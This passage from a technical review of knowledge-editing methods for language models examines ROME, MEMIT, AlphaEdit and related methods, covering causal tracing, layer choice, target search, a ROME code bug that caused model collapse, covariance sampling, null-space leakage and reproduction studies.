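The increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much the restored vector matters. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the model carries the information.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

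To check the tracing results, Meng and colleagues used ROME to make edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generality peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. For MEMIT, they used tracing to select a range of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. *Moir* (2026) also uses tracing to select the layers for six models, and reports that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14.

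### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

These comparisons used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that, for a particular fact, a layer's tracing result doesn't predict how well an edit at that layer works, although it should if tracing shows where the model stores the fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" applied causal tracing to 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. It measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing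 results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variance for tracing to explain, and most of it probably reflects the failure of that one layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with ZsRE. They also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew, and added MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment.

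Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing where information is carried while the model runs, but they treat where best to edit as a separate question. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific explanation. A rank-one edit needs an input direction $a$ that picks out the subject and an output direction $r$ that changes the answer, but the original matrix need not connect the two. $W_{\text{out}}$ typically maps a vector to one with a quarter as many entries, so it ignores most input directions. Those directions can still identify the subject, and the edit can connect them to an output direction that is normally inactive but would influence later layers if activated. The model then behaves as if a stored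 fact had been rewritten, although the edit has created a new path and the fact may never have been in that matrix.

The choice of layer still matters. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every fact and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. For CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, the single layer reached 98.7%, against 100% for the layers chosen fact by fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, at 82.6% against 89.0%. On ZsRE, picking layers at random lowered the success rate more in GPT-2 XL (85.4%, against 98.5% for layers that Datta and colleagues selected with a gradient-based score) than in Llama 2 (95.8% against 96.3%). The same score beat causal tracing by only 1.94% on average in GPT-2 XL, so tracing seems to find a reasonable region but not the best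 layer.

Even when averaged across facts, how closely tracing scores match editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. For single facts, the trace can also depend on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. The practical advice is to test edits at several layers on a small sample and use the layer that works.

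### Locating a behaviour

People who want to edit honesty or refusal face the same problem, and they may take a successful edit as evidence that the behaviour is located where they made the edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention modules. The original experimenters had trained simple classifiers to distinguish true from false answers using each head's activations, then selected the 16 heads where the classifiers worked best. Adding a steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

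The same kind of steering vector worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random heads, where it often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors with rank-one weight changes, trained to favour true answers over false ones. With these stronger edits, random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched the results of training the attention output matrices throughout the model. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each sufficient on their own, though none of them had scored well in the original search.

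Those edits were trained and changed attention, so the experiment does not directly test closed-form edits to a feed-forward block. But the inference that a behaviour is stored where an edit changes it is the same for both kinds of edit, and in this experiment it fails even when the edit is confined to a single head. Monitoring one location is therefore also a poor way to track truthfulness, since a change elsewhere can alter it just as much.

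### Searching for the target value

Once the layer is fixed, the search for the target value can begin. Meng and colleagues start from the value that the block returns at the last subject token and adjust it by gradient descent. At each step they substitute the candidate $z$ for the block's output, run the remaining layers and compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\!\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\right).$$

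$P_z$ denotes the model's predictions with $z$ in place, and $P$ its normal predictions. The first term is small when the new answer $o^*$ is likely after the prompt $p$. Each $x_j$ is a short random text placed before the prompt so that $z$ has to work in more than one context. The second term penalises changes in the model's predictions after $p'$, a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is a", because a model edited to place the tower in Rome should still predict that it is a tower. These changes are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

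MEMIT runs a similar search on the residual stream at the last layer of its range. The editor has to set several constants by hand. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists typical settings for GPT-J: at most 25 steps, a weight of 0.0625 on the drift penalty, and a cap on the size of the change at 0.75 times the length of the original vector. For LLaMA the cap is 0.9. These constants determine the residual used in the formula, but they aren't derived from the least-squares problem.

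The search can easily overfit. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the relation comes after the subject, so the vector at the subject's last token cannot depend on it. The loss rewards any vector that makes "Rome" likely at the end of the prompt, including one that promotes "Rome" whenever the tower is mentioned. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls this a "subject-dominant shortcut" and traces the overgeneralisation of ROME-like edits to it. The random prefixes vary only the text before the subject, and the drift penalty checks only one kind of sentence, so neither directly tests whether the model can still name the tower's designer.

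Edited models also give the new fact too high a probability. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports averages of 98–99% for models edited with AlphaEdit or EMMET, well above what unedited models give to facts they recall. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), GPT-J edited with ROME gave the new answer an average probability of 41% on multi-step questions for which that answer was usually not possible.

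The edited fact also looks different inside the model. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, an association with South Africa first appeared at layer 39; afterwards, "Germany" was already the leading candidate by layer 24. That is only one example, but *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly reports that ROME injects a signal at one layer of GPT-2 XL at about 35 times its normal strength. MEMIT makes smaller changes at each layer, but they still cause a sharp spike in later attention modules.

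Researchers have tried to improve the target without changing the closed-form solve. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) adds a penalty that concentrates the residual in fewer entries. *MetaKE* (2026) scores a target by the edited model's predictions, so the search accounts for how much of the target the weight update achieves.

### Spreading one residual over several layers

MEMIT computes a single target for each fact, at the last layer $L$ of its range. The share of the remaining gap that it assigns to layer $l$ is

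$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}.$$

Here $z$ is the target for the residual stream and $h^L$ is its current value, so the first of five layers receives a fifth of the gap. The target stays the same throughout. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the scheme scales the residual by layer but doesn't set a separate direction for each layer. This can be a problem because a vector added at layer 4 not only carries through the residual stream to layer 8 but also changes the outputs of layers 5 to 8.

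In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each layer's share contributes in Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They left the weights unchanged and added each share directly to its layer's output, so that a failure to match the key could not affect the result. The share at the last layer raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1.0, while the share at the first layer raised it by less than 0.1. When they ran a separate search for each layer, the rise was nearly 1.0 at every layer.

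This test is somewhat unfair to MEMIT, which isn't designed to make the whole edit with a fifth of the residual. The comparison of directions is more informative, and it showed that the further a layer was from the last one, the less the value with its assigned share resembled the value found by a search at that layer. Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the weights, in which the length of the full residual is multiplied by $L-l$. This factor is loose, because the same argument works with $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, which is always below one. The measurements therefore support the claim that distance matters better than the theorem does.

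Their remedy, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and runs a new search for each. They chose two layers after a trial in which they searched and edited layer by layer. In Llama 3, the search took 25 steps of gradient descent at the first layer, 11.1 at the second and 0.63 at the third, so almost nothing was left to correct after two edits.

BLUE improved 86 of the 96 scores in tests with four editing methods on 2,000 facts, edited in successive batches of 100. The average gain was 35.59%. The table shows BLUE's effect on CounterFact edits to Llama 3.

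| Method | Success rate | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6% | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9% | 97.3% | 75.2% |

Much of AlphaEdit's large lead over MEMIT on this test may have come from how MEMIT divided its target, not from MEMIT's least-squares objective, which would make the lead weaker evidence for AlphaEdit's null-space projection. With better residuals, MEMIT matches or nearly matches plain AlphaEdit on the first two measures and clearly beats it on locality. However, Li and colleagues took the scores without BLUE from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in setup could account for some of the change. BLUE also changes the residuals and the number of edited layers at the same time. It helped little where a method already worked well.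 AlphaEdit's success rate on GPT-J, for example, was 99.8% with and without it.

### How one ROME edit could wreck a model

In early 2024, several groups noticed that a single ROME edit could destroy a model's ability to produce coherent text. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found such cases in all three models it tested on CounterFact. Affected models often just repeated a word, and their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, usually jumped. In the worst case for GPT-2 XL, one edit raised perplexity from 69 to about 26,000.

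The derivation gives no reason to expect this, and the cause turned out to be in the code. ROME's formula uses one key throughout, the average $\bar k$ over texts that place random prefixes before the subject. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published program used $\bar k$ in some places and $k_u$, the key from the prompt without a prefix, in others:

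$$\Delta W_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1} k_u}.$$

Multiplying this by $k_u$ gives $v_* - Wk_u$, so the edit still works exactly for the plain prompt, and testing it on that prompt would not reveal the fault. But the denominator now measures the overlap between two different keys. This changes little if the keys are similar, but if they hardly overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes enormous for almost every other input.

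Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently traced the fault and measured it. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that caused collapse, while the numerator only doubled. They also explained why so few facts were affected. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its key is very different from the key the same word produces later in a text. Adding a prefix moves the subject out of first position, so $\bar k$ and $k_u$ differ greatly.

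Benz and colleagues reproduced the pattern with new examples. An edit that relocated China to Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China", raised perplexity 50-fold. An edit about Germany did no such damage when the name came in the middle of the prompt, and neither did one about Sri Lanka, whose name has more than one token. Llama 3 normally avoids the problem because its software puts a special marker before every text, so the subject is never first. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 also collapsed when they removed the marker.

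Using the same key everywhere fixes the bug. With $\bar k$ throughout, the highest perplexity among the formerly harmful edits to GPT-2 XL was 70.7, close to the unedited model's 69. Gupta and colleagues call the corrected version r-ROME. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J with r-ROME, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the original code. Using the unprefixed key everywhere also prevented collapse, but single edits generalised less well to paraphrases. These results cast doubt on older comparisons that used the original code. The bug probably caused some of ROME's fall to 50.2% after 10,000 successive edits in the MEMIT experiments.

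Correcting the code doesn't solve everything. In the GPT-2 XL cases where the original edit had damaged the model, the corrected edit did not, but it succeeded only 5.2% of the time. The edit had changed the value for $\bar k$, but the test prompt produced a very different key, $k_u$. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompt, success rose to 100%, although generality reached only 16.9%. Users are unlikely to add such a prefix. The failure comes from the method itself, because ROME assumes that one key can represent a subject wherever its name appears.

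A few collapses in Llama 2 also remain unexplained. They involve 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records, all with subjects that end in a full stop. The repair prevents these collapses, but it does not stop the gradual loss of ability over long series of edits, which Gupta and colleagues consider an inherent limitation of ROME.

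## What the protection term covers and what it misses

An edit with a well-chosen layer and target can still damage the rest of the model. ROME and MEMIT limit this damage through the key covariance $C$, and AlphaEdit does so through the preserved keys $K_0$. Both $C$ and $K_0$ come from a finite sample of text, usually Wikipedia. In the standard setup, which Kwon and colleagues used as their baseline, the sample was 100,000 English articles, or about 55 million tokens. Encyclopaedia articles contain little code, few worked arithmetic problems and hardly any conversations in which an assistant declines a request. The formulas shift changes towards directions that are rare in the sample, so an ability missing from the sample may suffer more than it would if the formulas left out $C$.

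### Wikipedia as a sample of what a model can do

Kwon and colleagues tested this with a method called Moir, which replaces Wikipedia with text the model wrote before any editing and changes nothing else about the edit. They started the model on one random token from its vocabulary, let it continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeated this 100,000 times without filtering the results. The random start made the samples more varied. When OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, started from its usual beginning-of-text marker, more than half of its samples opened with the same chat marker, and many were step-by-step maths solutions or refusals. With a random start, the samples included code in several languages, prose, quiz questions and French.

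The table shows benchmark scores after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in a single batch. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks with automatic tests.

| Model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, Wikipedia | GSM8K, own text | HumanEval, unedited | HumanEval, Wikipedia | HumanEval, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 62.2% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
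| Llama 3.1-8B | 77.8% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 61.0% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 77.3% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

Qwen3 lost nearly all its ability to do maths and write code when the sample was Wikipedia, but kept most of both when the sample was its own text. The choice of sample hardly mattered for the other two models. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for this difference, because Kwon and colleagues edited layers 12–17 in Qwen3 but layers 3–8 in Llama 3.1, and chose AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cut-off separately for each model.

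Some of Qwen3's gain in the table may come from weaker edits, since 62.0% of them succeeded with Wikipedia and only 47.4% with the model's own text. Sequential editing gives a fairer comparison. After 5,000 edits, success was 81.4% with Wikipedia and 85.3% with the model's own text, while GSM8K accuracy was 0.2% with Wikipedia and 56.5% with the model's own text. However, locality was worse with the model's own text. Qwen3 scored 57.3% on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts with Wikipedia but only 36.9% with its own text, and the other two models lost locality as well. This would be expected if the neighbourhood prompts, which ask for encyclopaedic facts, benefit most from an encyclopaedic sample. Kwon and colleagues describe the gain as extra coverage, but it seems from their figures to be partly a transfer of protection from one kind of text to another.

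Under MEMIT, the choice of text for the protection term mattered for all three models. After a batch of 2,000 edits, Llama 3.1 solved 4.0% of the GSM8K problems when the term was based on Wikipedia and 37.5% when it was based on the model's own text. After 5,000 edits both figures were practically zero, so using the model's own text only delayed the collapse.

Because OLMo 2's training data is public, Kwon and colleagues could also estimate $C$ from the training mixture, which is about 95% web pages, 2% code and less than 1% maths. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, GSM8K accuracy was 48.5% with this mixture, 48.3% with text generated by the model and about 35% with Wikipedia. Generated text therefore seems a workable substitute when a model's training data isn't public.

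One of the study's controls complicates the explanation. A different extract of Wikipedia, from the Dolma collection, raised the HumanEval score from 14.0% to 23.2%, close to the full mixture's 23.8%, though it presumably contains hardly any more code than the other extract. It raised the score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, by less than three points. A nine-point gap on HumanEval is only 15 problems, so the maths results are better evidence that the content of the sample matters. None of the study's six benchmarks measures refusal, the ability that people interested in safety would most want to protect.

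### Why the null space leaks

Fang and colleagues prove that preserved values stay exactly the same, but only when edits are limited to directions that no preserved key uses. In practice, AlphaEdit also permits directions with small nonzero eigenvalues, so each edit changes the preserved values slightly.

The cost of this rounding follows from a short calculation. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and $\mu_i$ their eigenvalues. The total squared movement of the preserved values is then

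$$\|\Delta W K_0\|^2 = \sum_i \mu_i\,\|\Delta W u_i\|^2.$$

The projection removes every term whose eigenvalue is above the cut-off $\varepsilon$. The remaining terms satisfy

$$\|\Delta W K_0\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

The real guarantee is therefore a limit proportional to the size of the weight change. This limit is useful while the change stays small. But the sum of many projected edits is itself a projected edit, and if its size keeps growing, the limit grows too.

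*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how far the preserved values moved over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, and called this movement knowledge leakage. AlphaEdit's leakage grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's. Unlike MEMIT, AlphaEdit has no penalty for moving the preserved values, which helps explain the result.

Without that penalty, AlphaEdit does not favour any permitted direction over another. For example, two directions might have eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.0001, both below the cut-off of 0.02 that Liu and colleagues cite. If the new key has a component of 1 along each, an exact edit that splits the change equally between them causes a disturbance of about $0.0025\,\|r\|^2$. Weighting the two directions by their inverse eigenvalues, as ROME's formula would, inserts the same value with a disturbance of about $0.0001\,\|r\|^2$, roughly 25 times less.

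BetaEdit puts the penalty back inside the permitted directions:

$$\Delta W = RK^\top P\left(\beta I + (KK^\top + \lambda K_0K_0^\top)P\right)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant for numerical stability. It also recomputes the projection from time to time so that it covers the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues report that this version still works after 10,000 sequential edits. They blame leakage for the damage that long sequences do to a model, but leakage cannot be the only cause. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT in its original tests after the same number of edits, even though it often leaks more.

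It is unclear how many directions the projection blocks. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports matrix ranks between 14,293 and 14,326, out of 14,336, for the five layers that AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3. The text supports two readings. If the ranks describe $K_0K_0^\top$, only 10 to 43 directions are completely unused by the preserved keys, far too few for thousands of edits with independent keys. If they describe the projection $P$, AlphaEdit blocks only 10 to 43 directions and permits the rest. On either reading, most of the directions that the edits use are also used by some preserved keys.

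The guarantee can also break after the edit. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) considers institutions, such as hospitals, that each compute AlphaEdit updates privately and then merge them into one shared model. An existing merging rule multiplies each update $\Delta_i P$ by a weight matrix $M_i$. The preserved keys then pass through $M_i$ before they reach the projection, so $PM_iK_0$ may not be zero even when $PK_0$ is. In GPT-2 XL, up to 14% of the merged update, measured by its length, lay outside the permitted directions. Edit success fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and locality from 64.4% to 60.2%. A plain average would have kept the updates within the permitted directions, because multiplying an update by a number does not rotate it. *FedAlphaEdit* instead derives merging weights that match AlphaEdit's formula, which brought both scores close to those achieved by editing all the facts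 in one place.

### An independent reproduction of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code, changing only what they needed to make it run. They applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100, as in the original paper, and reproduced its main results. On CounterFact, success was 99.3% in Llama 3, 99.5% in GPT-2 XL and 99.8% in GPT-J, and generality and locality were within about a percentage point of the published values. They also confirmed that editing reduces locality, which fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in Llama 3. Keeping an edit out of the main directions of a Wikipedia sample is evidently not enough to protect neighbouring facts.

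Suresh and Hariharan's scores for generated text did not match those in the original paper. One measure, consistency, compares what the model writes about an edited subject with reference texts. Their edited Llama 3 scored 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper. Editing cannot explain the whole gap, because their unedited model scored only 3.6. They traced part of the problem to the code that generates text in batches, which seems to misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The cause could be another fault in the code or real damage that the probability-based scores don't detect, and they could not determine which.

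They then tried five models that the original paper had not covered.

| Model | CounterFact success, before | CounterFact success, after | Locality, before | Locality, after | ZsRE success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 15.3% | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 11.2% | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 15.7% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 96.8% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4% | 48.9% | 54.5% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
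| Gemma 2 (2B) | 12.8% | 45.3% | 86.1% | 55.2% | 0.4% |

The edits had almost no effect on Phi-3's CounterFact score. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's storage format may be responsible, since it combines some matrices that other models keep separate, which could make the program look for the subject's key in the wrong place. This explanation is incomplete, because the matrix that AlphaEdit changes is not among the combined ones, and storing two matrices as one does not alter what they compute. A bigger problem is that even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities where only one was right, which makes it impossible to tell whether an edit worked. The Phi-3 result is therefore better treated as a failed test than as evidence against AlphaEdit.

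Gemma 2 is more informative. Its first results were also near zero, partly because its tokenizer added an extra marker to each answer and the scoring program then read the wrong positions. After Suresh and Hariharan fixed this, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.0001, yet the edits still mostly failed. They suspect a design feature of Gemma 2, which normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. The contribution of the block is then roughly

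$$g \odot \frac{m}{\operatorname{rms}(m)}, \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}k,$$

where $\operatorname{rms}(m)$ is the typical size of the entries in $m$ and $g$ is a vector of fixed scaling factors. AlphaEdit takes over MEMIT's way of setting targets, which assumes that adding $r$ to the block's output adds $r$ to the residual stream. After normalisation that is no longer true. Making $r$ ten times longer, for example, mostly changes the direction of the contribution and hardly its length.

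If an edit leaves $m$ unchanged for a preserved key, the normalised output is also unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan's claim that normalisation could also invalidate the assumptions of the null-space projection therefore doesn't follow. Normalisation can, however, interfere with inserting the new fact. An editor could probably deal with this by defining the target before the normalisation step, though the study did not try it.

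All the models in these experiments are dense, so every token passes through the same feed-forward block in a given layer. The results may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks. Someone editing such a model would need a separate covariance for each block, estimated only from the tokens that reach it, and would have to know which blocks a reworded prompt will use.

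The original paper stopped at 3,000 edits, and the reproduction went on to 10,000. At 5,000, success in all four tested models was between 48% and 50%, no better than chance on a test with two options. At 10,000, GPT-2 XL and the 3B version of Llama 3.2 were still in that range, but Llama 3 had recovered to 69.4% and GPT-J to 97.8%. Suresh and Hariharan propose that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. Another 5,000 edits seem unlikely to repair the first 5,000. Kwon and colleagues found 82.9% success in Llama 3.1 after 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits, although they scored it differently. The collapse at exactly 5,000 edits may well be an artefact, so the benchmark results over the whole sequence are more useful.

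Llama 3, the most capable model, was clearly damaged on those benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, it started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Guessing would score higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, declined gradually to the level of the GPT models. GPT-J was fairly stable on all three added benchmarks, but its scores started lower and had less room to fall on most of them.

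The third added benchmark, XSTest, mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama 3's score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply, although none of the edits had anything to do with refusal. Long editing runs therefore need safety tests even if every edit concerns a harmless fact. The drop is not evidence that editing facts makes a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, because the score combines refusing too little with refusing too much, and a model that can no longer answer yes or no will also score badly.

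### Distortion in weak directions

$C$ describes the inputs to the edited matrix. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, focus instead on the output representations. They argue that these differ enormously in size from one direction to another, and that an edit most distorts the directions where they are smallest.

They collect the hidden vectors that a layer produces for $n$ inputs, subtract the mean, and put the results side by side in a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular principal directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the model's signal along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit adds a component $c_k$ in that direction, the change relative to the normal signal is

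$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

With 10,000 inputs, for instance, a direction with a singular value of 200 has a typical signal of 2, and one with a singular value of 0.2 has a typical signal of 0.002. A disturbance of 0.01 changes the strong signal by 0.5% but is five times the size of the weak one. Ren and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it follows directly from the definition of $R_k$. The important questions are whether models have such weak directions, whether edits disturb them, and whether the disturbance matters.

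They list three assumptions. The singular values must be very uneven, which they call dimensional collapse. Each edit must be small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect. The principal directions must stay roughly fixed during editing.

The paper's evidence for dimensional collapse comes from measurements of Llama 3.1. In layer 5, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is about 0.000003. That ratio is near the limit of single-precision arithmetic, so some of the smallest values may be rounding error. The paper's broader measure, effective rank, counts how many directions carry a meaningful share of the signal. It is 76–80% of the maximum in the sampled layers from 5 to 25, which indicates little collapse there, and falls to 25% only in layer 31, the last.

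The linear approximation is the least troublesome assumption for ROME and its relatives, because the effect at the edited layer is normally exactly linear and only later layers need the approximation. The assumption that directions stay stable is more doubtful. Ren and colleagues found that strong directions stay fairly stable during early edits but weak ones drift quickly, and their argument is about the weak ones. They reply that drift probably makes the damage worse, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

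After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 did occur in directions with small singular values. Even a single edit often changed many directions by more than their normal signal. To see whether this distortion affects behaviour, Ren and colleagues correlated the median of $R_k$ with the four standard measures at successive points in a sequence of edits. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 means the score always fell as distortion rose. An asterisk marks those with a p-value below 0.05.

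| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | −0.86* | −0.96* | −0.20 | −0.77* |
| Generality | −0.86* | −0.42 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Locality | −0.91* | −0.73* | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| Portability | −0.86* | −0.81* | 0.35 | −0.66 |

The pattern is strong for ROME, and for MEMIT except on generality. WISE, which stores edits in additional weights, shows it only for success rate. AlphaEdit doesn't show it at all. Its scores stayed fairly stable over the sequence, so there was little decline to correlate with.

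These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Judging by the p-values, each was calculated from only nine data points. Distortion also tends to grow as edits accumulate, while ROME's and MEMIT's performance falls, so any other quantity that grew with the number of edits, such as the total size of the weight change, would have produced similar correlations. A better test would compare edits that cause different amounts of distortion at the same point in the sequence.

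A large relative change in a weak direction may also be harmless. Later layers multiply the representation by their own weights, so the effect of a change of 0.01 depends on its absolute size, not on how weak the direction normally is. It does damage only if some later layer is very sensitive to that direction. Ren and colleagues argue that large relative changes alter the geometry that later layers rely on, not that weak directions carry important information. They call their framework "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". The hypothesis is reasonable for ROME and MEMIT, but AlphaEdit's results give it no support so far.

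### What standard tests miss after a single edit

Long sequences of edits make damage easy to see. Gu and colleagues ask whether one edit already does some that the usual scores do not detect. They write the weight change as $\Delta W = UV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are input directions and those of $U$ are the output vectors the edit adds. For a key $z$ whose value should stay the same, the disturbance satisfies

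$$\|\Delta W z\| \le \|U\|\,\|V^\top z\|.$$

For one edit this reduces to the leakage in ROME's derivation, $|a^\top z|\,\|r\|$.

Gu and colleagues also claim that least-squares edits cannot avoid interference. An upper limit on the disturbance does not prove this, because the disturbance could be far below the limit. ROME's formula supports the claim better, since its minimum disturbance is above zero whenever the sampled keys span the space. A weighted sum of the editing and preservation errors always has a minimum, which MEMIT computes, but usually no solution brings both errors to zero. Gu and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they argue that the two goals have no common solution unless the protected keys are parallel to the edited one.

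Their experiments are more useful than their theory. In one, they added a penalty to ROME's target search to protect five randomly chosen entities. When the penalty's weight exceeded 0.05, the search did not converge within 1,000 steps, while the usual number is 25. In another, they removed the drift penalty from the search, and scores on ZsRE fell only slightly, from 96.22% to 96.20% for success and from 98.39% to 98.28% for locality. They infer that the standard scores are too coarse to detect small disturbances, but the scores would also barely change if the penalty did little for single edits.

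In one of their examples, they edited Llama 2 to change which team it gave for the basketball player Klay Thompson. Before the edit, the model's answer about Thompson's former teammate Steph Curry was that he had only ever played for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, the answer still began with "The Golden State Warriors" but added that he had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still got a perfect locality score, because such scores often compare only the start of the answer.

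To detect this kind of instability, Gu and colleagues ask each question in six wordings, sample five answers to each, and convert the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. They calculate how much the answers to one wording differ from each other, and how much the average answer differs between wordings. The mean of these two numbers is the uncertainty $U$, and the result of interest is its relative growth after an edit:

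$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{post}} - U_{\text{pre}}}{U_{\text{pre}}}.$$

Single edits with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit raised uncertainty by 12% to 86% in every combination of model and dataset tested. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit caused the smallest increase on all three datasets. On ZsRE, for example, the increase was 31%, compared with 42% for MEMIT and 44% for ROME.

The measure was checked against human ratings, from 0 to 5, of answers to 20 questions and related follow-ups. Ratings fell after editing with all three methods, even though at least 91% of the edits counted as successful. For AlphaEdit, the average rating on one set of follow-ups fell from 3.60 to 2.90. ROME had both the lowest final ratings and the largest growth in uncertainty. But average ratings already differed between methods before any editing, from about 2.8 for ROME to about 3.8 for AlphaEdit. The ratings confirm that answers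 got worse, but these initial differences make them a poor basis for ranking the methods.

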